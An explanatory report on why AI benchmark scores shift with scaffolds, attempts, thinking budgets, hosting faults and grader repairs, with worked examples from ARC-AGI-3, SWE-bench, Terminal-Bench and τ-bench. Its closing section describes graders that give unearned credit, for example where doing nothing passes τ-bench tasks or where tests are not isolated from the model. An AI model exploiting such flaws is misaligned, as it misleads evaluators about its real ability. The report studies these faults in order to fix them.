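OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra listed its 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. A footnote explained that Astra had run with OpenAI's own scaffold. TNW reports that the comparison with Sol spread widely without that caveat, including in TNW's own coverage. Two things changed between 7.8% and 99.9%, and the Standard harness score separates them:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

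By this count, the new scaffold accounts for about 37 of the 92 points and the new model for about 55, which is still a very large gain for two months.

That figure is right only if everything else stayed the same. The task set was the same, since ARC Prize does not put scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. Reasoning effort is not a problem either, because 7.8% and 62.7% are each model's best score across effort levels under the official scaffold.

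The Standard harness is harder to check. ARC Prize's description from April, OpenAI's from July and ARC Prize's from September all fit the same design, in which the model's visible replies carry over to later turns, but the code may still have differed. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* labels the software a beta version and describes features that could affect a score, such as retrying an action that the model has formatted incorrectly. The code is public, so anyone could compare the July and September versions. Re-running Sol on the newer version would show whether any differences affected its score. Until somebody does that, 55 points is the best available estimate of Astra's lead under this harness, but it remains unconfirmed.

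Even a confirmed lead could overstate Astra's general ability. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that leading models had probably trained on many tasks resembling those in the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, intentionally or not. If Astra's training included games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, its gain on that benchmark would be real but would apply to a narrower range of tasks than it appears to.

The lead might also be larger under the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize has Astra's score there, but not Sol's. If the two settings added 25 points to Sol's score on the semi-private games, as they did on the public ones, Sol would score about 33% and Astra would lead by about 66 points at maximum effort. If they multiplied Sol's score by 2.9, which also fits the public result, Sol would score about 22% and Astra would lead by 76 points. Comparing 99.9% with 7.8% exaggerates the lead under either assumption,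 but 55 points may be too low for people who use these models with their memory features on.

ARC Prize now promises to report scores from the two harnesses separately and label them, but its *Results* has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 with no harness labels. It gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 30.16% for Opus 5 later that month and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. Anyone who plots that column will attribute the harness's effect to the models. Several later models score above 97%, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, so the benchmark can no longer measure progress among the top models.

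### Scaffold effects on coding benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but scaffolds also matter on coding benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark, the record rose by only six points. A tracker that switched scaffolds during those months could have shown a larger gain from the switch than from all the new models.

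On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, its computing environments and its limits on how many tokens a model could use, then re-ran key models. Their scores improved significantly. Epoch's default graph now shows only results from the new version, so that readers don't mistake the upgrade for progress. But a reader who compares a score saved in January with one from March will make that mistake. And because Epoch changed all three things together, we can't tell from the re-run how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

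The old differences may not apply to current models. By September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the top three models all scored between 96% and 97% with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. At that level, no better scaffold could add 11 points. (These scores are also well above the 83.6% ceiling that OpenAI's audit had suggested, so memorised solutions probably contributed.)

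In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested three sizes of the same OpenAI model under two scaffolds. Terminus-2 gives a model only a command line, while Codex is OpenAI's own product.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

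The full model leads the smallest one by 13 points under Terminus-2 and by less than 3 under Codex. Many of this benchmark's tests are faulty, so the scores themselves are doubtful, but both scaffolds were run on the same tests. The result fits Epoch AI's observation that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. METR's change of evaluation software also affected some models more than others.

The choice of scaffold can reverse a ranking. With the generic scaffold Terminus-2, CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, six points ahead of GPT-5.4. In the developers' own reports, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%. Opus 4.6 scored higher with Terminus-2 than in Anthropic's report, so a developer's setup doesn't always produce the higher score. Some of the reversal may come from differences other than the scaffold, because even with Codex, CAIS measured three points less for GPT-5.4 than OpenAI had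 reported.

### Common scaffolds and the model's own

Models are easier to compare when they all run in the same minimal scaffold, with the same prompt and tools, because a company can't then raise its score by working harder on the software around its model. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model invites people to tune it to the benchmark. The maintainers of SWE-bench's own leaderboard therefore avoid adjusting their scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, to get higher scores. They make only general fixes and clarifications, and record its version number with the results.

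Tuning a model's scaffold can greatly raise its score. Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia, according to TNW. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) also reports clear gains on the 25 public games when a system automatically revised its own scaffold using feedback from play. These results show what a model and its software can do together on those games, but they are a poor guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar task without that preparation.

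OpenAI argues for using a model's own scaffold because the company trains and deploys its models with their past reasoning available. If evaluators remove that reasoning, they test a condition that users of ChatGPT and Codex don't face. Epoch AI agrees that evaluators have to use leading products such as Claude Code if they want to learn what the best systems can do.

A common scaffold can also skew a comparison, because the same restriction can hurt one model more than another. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, the supposedly common scaffold put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

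Using a common scaffold doesn't fully separate the model from its software either. ARC Prize gives models no tools, but it acknowledges that a company may run its own behind the API, where evaluators can't see them. If a company added a better memory system behind its API, scores on the Standard harness would rise even though the underlying model was the same. ARC Prize expects the best scaffold ideas to end up behind the API. It gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which people asked a model to reason step by step, a technique that began outside the model and that OpenAI later built into o1.

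In response to OpenAI's July results, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed allowing general-purpose settings that are available to all API users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, but not scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark. This rule permits retained reasoning and compaction but excludes the replay scaffold. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

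That is a sensible rule for deciding which scores to publish, but it doesn't make them comparable over time. To plot a trend, trackers need to keep the same scaffold or re-run old models whenever it changes.

### Running both models under both scaffolds

Evaluators can check whether a new scaffold has distorted a comparison by running the old and new models under both the old and new scaffolds, with the same tasks, reasoning effort and limits. If the two models gain different amounts from the new scaffold, a tracker should publish the gap between them under each scaffold.

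Re-running one model isn't enough here either. If CAIS had tried Codex only on the full GPT-5.4, it would have estimated the scaffold's effect at about 4 points. That estimate would have been more than 10 points too low for the smallest model.

Companies often build memory features that work only with their own models, so evaluators can't always test two models with the same two scaffolds. They can still test each model once with a common scaffold and once with the general features its developer provides. For Astra and Sol, ARC Prize needs only one more result, Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games. If an older model has no such features, a comparison using each model's own scaffold includes the developer's software progress, and the tracker should describe it that way.

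Evaluators can measure how much retained reasoning and compaction each contribute by changing one setting at a time, for example by adding a run with retained reasoning but no compaction. They should also repeat the runs to rule out noise.

Records of the runs can reveal a problem before anyone pays to test all four combinations. OpenAI became suspicious partly because Sol thought for a long time before each action and still made little progress. Once Sol could see its earlier reasoning, it spent less time on each action. If a model thinks as long before its fiftieth action as before its first, evaluators should check the exact text the scaffold sends it.

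## Changing the number of attempts, the thinking budget and other sampling settings

Evaluators can get a higher score from the same model without changing the tasks, the grader or the scaffold. They can let the model try each task several times, think for longer or take more steps. They can also run the whole benchmark several times and publish the best result.

### Several attempts at each task

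Most trackers report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 30% chance of solving a task in one attempt has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. On such tasks, a tracker that switched from pass@1 to pass@5 would show a gain of 53 percentage points for the same model.

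The formula applies to one task and can give a badly wrong result when applied to a benchmark's average score. Suppose a model scores 30% because it always solves the same 30 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass@5 is also 30%. A model that solves half the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the rest also averages 30%, but its pass@5 is 49%. Evaluators therefore need the results for each task to convert one kind of score into the other.

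A benchmark can also require all k attempts at a task to succeed, which makes the chance of passing pᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Artificial Analysis scores one of its data-analysis tests this way, with five attempts per task. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts at each task scores about 59% under this rule.

Pass@k uses the answer key to pick out the successful attempt, but evaluators can also use extra attempts without the key, for example by taking the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer to a four-option question 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, a vote over 64 attempts is right about 95% of the time. If the model gives one of the wrong answers slightly more often than the right one, voting lowers its accuracy on that question.

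In early 2025, *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* compared three GPQA Diamond scores measured under different settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% in a mode that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel, Grok 3 beta scored 84.6% with a vote over 64 attempts, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 79.7% at high effort. The article lists these settings, but a tracker that copied only the scores would credit the models with differences that may come from the extra attempts.

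Anthropic has used a method it calls "high compute" on coding tasks. The method samples several solutions, discards those that break the project's visible tests, and uses a scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified from 77.2% to 82.0%.

### Publishing the best run

Choosing the best of several complete runs inflates a score even if each run allows only one attempt per task. The average excess is the standard deviation of the runs' scores multiplied by a number that grows slowly with the number of runs: 1.16 for five runs, 1.54 for ten and 1.97 for 25. In the earlier example of a model tested at five settings, the standard deviation was 2 points, so the best score was 2.3 points too high on average. With 25 runs, it would be 3.9 points too high on average.

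The average of several runs has no such bias and varies less. Over five runs its standard deviation is 2 ÷ √5, or 0.9 points. If a developer publishes the average for one model and the best of five for the next, readers will see 2.3 points of progress that didn't happen.

A mild form of this selection is common. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reported the higher of each model's scores with and without extended thinking, the private reasoning that users can switch on. However, it identified which mode produced each result.

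### How Anthropic's SWE-bench settings changed

Anthropic reported SWE-bench Verified scores for successive models and changed its method almost every time. The table comes from its launch pages and system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. A dash means Anthropic's description of the result does not give the setting.

| Model | Tasks | Tools | Thinking | Runs averaged | Score |
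|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 489 | 3 | off | 16 | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 500 | 2 | off | – | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 500 | 2 | up to 200,000 tokens | 10 | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 500 | – | off | 5 | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 500 | – | maximum effort | 25 | 80.8% |

The figure of 16 runs in the first row comes from *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, which gives it for the model's high-compute score of 70.3%. R&D World reports the ordinary score as 62.3%, while Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* reports 63.7%. Both can be right, because a score of 63.7% on 489 tasks becomes 62.3% on 500 if the 11 omitted tasks count as failures.

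Moving from 5 runs to 25 makes the average less noisy but shouldn't raise or lower it. The other settings could shift the average, and for some of them Anthropic published scores for the same model under both settings.

| Model | Change of setting | Before | After | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64,000 tokens of thinking | 80.9% | 80.6% | −0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | extra instructions in the prompt | 80.8% | 81.4% | 0.6 |
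| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | context of 1 million tokens | 77.2% | 78.2% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | high compute | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (489 tasks) | high compute | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | high compute | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | high compute | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 |

Changes to thinking, prompts and context each moved the score by a point or less, so they probably explain little of the rise from 62% to 81%. This is less certain for the older models, since Anthropic tested these changes only on later ones. High compute had a much larger effect. From Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the gain was 4.5 points on single attempts and 1.8 with high compute. Comparing Sonnet 4's single-attempt score with Sonnet 4.5's high-compute score would show a gain of 9.3 points, while comparing Sonnet 4's high-compute score with Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt score would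 show a fall of 3.

Once progress slows, even small effects matter. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* shows Opus 4.6 improving on Opus 4.5 by 0.52 points, but it uses the Opus 4.6 score with the extra instructions, which told the model to use its tools as much as possible and write its own tests first. Anthropic's main score for Opus 4.6 is slightly below its score for Opus 4.5. Keenable does warn readers that the settings changed between releases.

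Anthropic went back to averaging five runs for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and kept effort at the maximum setting. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also reports most scores at each model's highest available effort.

### Reasoning effort and limits

Extra thinking made no difference to Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, but it can matter a lot elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic measured 55.1% for Opus 4.6 at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum. This 10.3-point range is almost twice Opus 4.6's 5.6-point lead over Opus 4.5 in the same system card. The effect of extra thinking also depends on the scaffold, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

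A higher effort setting can also lower a score. On MCP-Atlas, which tests how well models use software tools, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum. Opus 4.5 had scored 62.3%, so the newer model beats it at high effort but not at maximum. Anthropic put the lower figure in its main table to avoid cherry-picking. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that on two benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower at maximum effort than one level below, and cost more.

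Effort-level names have no fixed meaning. Princeton University's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini* defines low, medium and high as 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 reasoning tokens for most companies' models. Anthropic's standard setup for Opus 4.5 was also called "high" but had a budget of 64,000 tokens.

Developers also sometimes misreport their own settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally listed a limit of a million tokens for one test. Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited budget six days later. It also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, changing the effort level at which the model had done best on a simulated business test from maximum to high.

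A limit on tokens or steps affects the score only if some runs reach it. When Anthropic tested Claude 4 on TAU-bench, a simulation of customer service, it raised the limit from 30 steps to 100. Most runs still finished within 30 steps, and only one went past 50. Evaluators can estimate the effect of raising a limit by counting the saved runs that succeeded only after passing the old one. If 4% of runs did, the higher limit added about 4 points. This estimate assumes that the model didn't know about the limit. Epoch AI's prompt for SWE-bench Verified states the token budget, so a model might work differently if the budget were larger.

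A token limit can become more generous for newer models even when the rule that sets it stays the same. Artificial Analysis limits models without reasoning to 16,384 output tokens, but allows each reasoning model as many as its developer permits. If a developer doubles the maximum for its next model, that model can use more tokens for reasoning.

### Two kinds of noise

Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in four software packages for running GPQA Diamond. A low temperature makes repeated runs agree more closely, but it does not make the benchmark a more precise measure of ability.

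Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises from the choice of questions, since another equally good set would suit a given model slightly better or worse. Their variances add up to the total variance. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same at both temperatures.

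For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a single run is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

where *p* is the score and *N* is the number of questions. For a score of 77% on GPQA Diamond, this is √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198), or 3.0 points. Epoch AI's results for a gpt-oss model, which ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures, all lie within one standard error of 77%.

That comparison slightly overstates chance variation, because the model faced the same 198 questions at every setting, so chance differences between the results could come only from prediction noise. Wang's statistical model of question difficulty implies that prediction noise is about half of the total variance, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run. But 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest of several results. With eight equally good settings and one run of each, the extremes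 would be six points apart on average, so chance could explain the whole range. Chance would explain less of the range if Epoch averaged many runs at each setting.

Averaging repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. On GPQA Diamond, unlimited runs would reduce the standard error only from 3.0 points to about 2.1. Evaluators typically average 8 to 32 runs of this benchmark, according to Epoch AI.

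Published error margins often cover only part of the noise. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 scored 59.27% ± 1.34% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 over 1,335 trials. The formula gives that margin if *N* is 1,335, but the trials were 15 runs of each of 89 tasks. If half the variance is data noise, the standard error for tasks of this kind in general is about 3.8 points. Anthropic's margin is still reasonable for comparing settings on the same 89 tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 57.76% ± 1.05% with half the thinking budget, and that 1.5-point drop could easily be chance.

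### Comparing models on the same questions

Evaluators can detect much smaller differences with a paired test, which compares two models question by question. Models of similar ability tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the data noise cancels out.

In an invented example, two models answer the same 200 questions. Both are right on 132 and both are wrong on 44. Model A alone is right on 18, and model B alone on 6. A scores 75% and B scores 69%. If evaluators ignore the pairing, the standard error of the 6-point gap is 4.5 points, and the gap could well be chance. With the pairing, only the 24 questions on which the models differ contribute, and

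standard error = √((24 ÷ 200 − 0.06²) ÷ 200) = 2.4 points

The gap is now 2.5 standard errors, more than the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require.

Combining paired tests with repeated runs helps even more. The table shows Wang's estimates of the smallest significant difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that score around 50%.

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
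|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Readers rarely have each model's answers to individual questions, but Wang found a rule of thumb that doesn't need them. When each model has one run, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For example, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 7.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (59.1% to 52.0%). For 66 tasks, the rule gives a standard error of 6.1 points. Artificial Analysis ran each task three times, which could reduce this to 3.5 points at best. The lead is between 1.2 and 2 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

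The rule is only a guide here. Wang tested it on benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong and warns that these formulas become unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions.

### Equal budgets

Paired tests can show that a difference is not due to chance, but not whether it comes from the model or from a larger budget. To separate the two, evaluators can plot score against cost or tokens, with several effort levels for each model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 used 40% fewer output tokens at low effort than at maximum effort. A hypothetical rival that scored 61% with that smaller number of tokens would look 4 points worse than Opus 4.6's best score of 65.4%, but it would be 6 points better than Opus 4.6 at low effort.

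Princeton's page on *Claude-3.7 Sonnet High (February 2025)* lists cost beside accuracy and marks the results that no other result beats on both. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 54% with one scaffold, at a cost of $389, and 24% with another, at $73. More expensive runs don't always score higher, though. On CORE-Bench Hard, a $66 run scored 38% and a $72 run scored 24%.

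A cost chart can also reveal progress that a leaderboard of scores alone would hide. According to AINews' *Claude Opus 4.5 sets new benchmark for coding agents and safety*, Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens.

A higher budget is a real gain for users if they can choose the same setting and the better results are worth the cost and the wait. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, developers could set a thinking budget of up to 128,000 tokens, so they could buy the extra reasoning. But The Decoder reports that Anthropic recommends using Opus 5's low and medium effort settings broadly. A chart of scores at maximum effort may therefore show results that most users never see.

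Extra attempts help people who can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model five times and keep the version that passes, so pass@5 is close to that programmer's success rate. Someone who gets five different answers to a medical question is no better off if one of them is right but they can't tell which. Anthropic's high-compute method doesn't use the hidden tests, so users could in principle apply it themselves, but they would need a scoring model as good as Anthropic's internal one.

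To find out whether a gain from a larger budget is new, evaluators can give the same budget to the old model. If the old model improves just as much, its users could have had that gain before the new model came out. If it doesn't improve, the new model is better at using the larger budget, and a tracker should count that as progress.

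## Harness bugs, grading errors and faulty access to the model

Scores can change because someone fixes a mistake in the harness, the grader or the connection to the model. If the mistake made models fail tasks they could do, as SciCode's short time limit did, the fix looks like progress. Fixing a mistake that gave models credit for work they hadn't done lowers scores and can hide real progress.

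### Faulty access to the model

To find out how much the choice of host affects scores, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each, and kept everything else constant. Scores varied between hosts for every model. Some hosts returned rate-limit errors, refusing requests because too many had arrived. Others returned empty or cut-off replies, or stopped a response at a lower token limit than they advertised. Epoch retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. It used this rule only for the experiment and normally clears all errors before publishing a score.

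Another fault produced no error message. Epoch ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts. Bedrock didn't receive the correct reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who ran only one level would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The interface can affect scores even more than the host does. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, reported that its M2 model scored 87 on τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation, when it was given its reasoning from earlier turns, and 64 when it wasn't. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, which many applications use, had no way to send that reasoning back to the model. OpenAI later found the same fault in ARC Prize's scaffold for ARC-AGI-3. MiniMax sells access to M2 through its own interface, so it had an interest in the result. The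 effect was smaller on the other benchmarks it reported, including BrowseComp, a test of web research (12.6 points), and SWE-bench Verified (2.2 points), so no fixed correction would work for every benchmark.

Connection errors affect long tasks more than short ones. If one call in a thousand fails and the harness can't recover, the errors cause 0.1% of attempts to fail on a question that takes a single call, but about 18% on a task that takes 200 calls (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Trackers have been moving towards longer tasks, so good error handling matters more than it used to.

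### Why new models suffer most

Epoch AI found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving the then-new GLM-4.6 than the more established Qwen3. New models often come out with bugs that hosts fix over the following weeks, but independent evaluators want to publish results quickly. A new model may also need a feature that common software doesn't support yet. MiniMax published its warning a week after M2's launch because it had already seen many users run the model without its earlier reasoning.

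These early bugs can create a false upward trend. Suppose a tracker had tested M2 at launch through a faulty interface and recorded 64. After the interface is repaired, a successor scores 88. The tracker shows a gain of 24 points, but M2 would score 87 through the repaired interface, so the successor is one point better.

Faults in testing at launch create a false gain when they become smaller from one launch to the next. If every new model lost the same number of points, all the scores would be too low but the gaps between them would be right. Progress will instead seem to have stalled if a tracker re-tests its older models after repairs but tests the newest one through a connection that still has bugs.

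Trackers handle failed requests differently, and a single tracker may not treat them the same way in all its benchmarks. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, has a person review any question that still fails, and withholds results affected by persistent failures. But in AutomationBench-AA, its test of business workflows, a task that ends in an error scores zero.

### Memory and time on the test machine

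When a model writes and runs programs, the limits of the computer it uses can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the test environment, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory. An evaluator can set a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate limit at which the system shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended value, so a brief spike in memory use could end the attempt. The official leaderboard used a system that was more tolerant of such spikes.

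Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended values to no limit. Environment errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest setting to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to no limit.

As resources rose to three times the recommended level, errors fell by almost two-thirds, but the score changed by no more than noise because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points and the score rose by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise. The rest came from the extra resources making the test easier.

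Extra memory can also change which models do well. In one statistics task, some models first install a large set of data-science packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. It recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

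Time limits can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with the generic scaffold Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when attempts were given up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Some of Codex's advantage under the standard limit therefore came from working faster.

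When tasks have a time limit, a host could also raise a model's score by serving it faster, since the model would get more done before the deadline. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of API traffic, although it hasn't measured the effect formally. Artificial Analysis gives each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task at least two hours and sees no consistent differences between models caused by its time limits.

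### Graders that reject correct work

Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, announced in May 2026, fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). In 16 of the 28, the instructions and the tests conflicted. Another fault, found in 12 tasks, was that outside software or websites had changed, and 8 tasks had environment problems such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault. Buchanan and colleagues, who led the work, ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions.

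Five tasks account for most of the change in scores.

| Task | Average pass rate, version 2.0 | Average pass rate, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |

On these tasks, the old tests had often rejected valid solutions. Together, the five repairs raise the whole benchmark's average score by 3.4 points. Across all 28 tasks, rising pass rates add 4.9 points and falling ones subtract 0.6. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, but at least one fall has a clear cause. In a document-formatting task, a broken build had left the grader with nothing to compare answers against, so it accepted wrong ones. After the repair, the task's average pass rate dropped from 53.3% to 36.7%.

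The repairs helped strong models most. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points with Claude Code, while the two weakest combinations of model and agent lost points. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak models still failed them after they became solvable.

An earlier set of repairs isolates the effect of the test environment. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, changed the environments of all 89 tasks so that Claude Code could run in them properly. For example, it installed a package whose absence had crashed the scaffold. By Z.ai's figures, these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. That 5.5-point rise is almost as large as the lead Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6 over Opus 4.5 on the same benchmark.

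Model-based graders need repairs too. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 of its index. The update replaced three older judges with one newer model and fixed the banking test's grader, which had wrongly marked some conversations in which the tested model recovered from an earlier problem. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point. The largest rise was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

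The four affected tests made up 44% of the index, so for the index to rise 2.7 points, Muse Spark 1.2 must have gained about 6 points on them on average (2.7 ÷ 0.44). Artificial Analysis applied the new version to all its published results, so the rise would look like progress only to someone comparing the new score with one saved before the change.

In September, Artificial Analysis also gave slow SciCode programs more time to run. That month it corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key of AA-LCR, its test on long documents, and gave that test's judge new instructions. In November, it regraded every model on CritPt v2 after the benchmark's developers improved the grading.

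A tracker that uses a commercial model as its judge can't keep that judge fixed indefinitely. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis had to replace the judges for two of its tests because Google was withdrawing the models it used.

A judging model can also be inconsistent without anyone changing it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge of the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas on 500 tasks. Given identical input twice at temperature zero, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected correct paraphrases of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allowed numerical answers to be up to 5% off, but it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40.

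Suppose the judge is just as inconsistent on models' own answers, and its verdicts are equally likely to change in either direction. Grading the same 500 answers again would then typically move the score by 1.7 points (√72 ÷ 500), which is more than the 0.4 points by which Opus 4.6 at high effort beat Opus 4.5 on this benchmark. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) warns that the reliability of judges can become a bottleneck as models advance.

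### Credit that models did not earn

Graders can also make the opposite error and accept work that doesn't complete the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for finding such problems and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven, a positive result did not reliably mean that the model had completed the task. In seven, some tasks were impossible or could be passed without the intended skill. The paper also measures the size of several errors and uses the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

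| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | tests not isolated from the model | up to 100% without solving a task |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | doing nothing passes some tasks | 38 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | signs of one type of attack counted as success | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | tests cover too few kinds of input | 31 points too high |
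| WebArena (tasks on websites) | loose text matching and an unchecked judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

The τ-bench fault shows how unearned credit can distort a trend. Some simulated customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. The grader checks the database, so an agent that never replies also passes these tasks. Such an agent scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

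A model that always gets these tasks right, and solves a share *p* of the others, scores

score = 0.38 + 0.62p

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks. If a model passes those tasks too, a real gain of 10 points on the others adds only 6.2 points to its score. But GPT-4o scored below 38%, so it must have failed some of the tasks that an inactive agent passes. A later model that was only more reluctant to act could gain many points without getting better at serving customers.

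Some of these benchmarks have since been at least partly repaired. Zhu and colleagues fixed CVE-Bench, which reduced its overestimate by 33 points. *WebArena Verified* reports an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks that replaced loose text matching with stricter comparisons. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified* documentation, an agent must now give a specific reason when a task is impossible, instead of answering "N/A". The WebArena repairs also cut wrongful failures by about 11% for the one agent tested.

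τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, has the same fault. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 of its airline and banking tasks and found that an agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of the airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench offers a cleaned set of airline tasks that excludes tasks with other faults, such as past dates that make a request impossible. For SWE-Lancer, KernelBench and OSWorld, readers should check which version of the benchmark produced a score before they use it in a trend.

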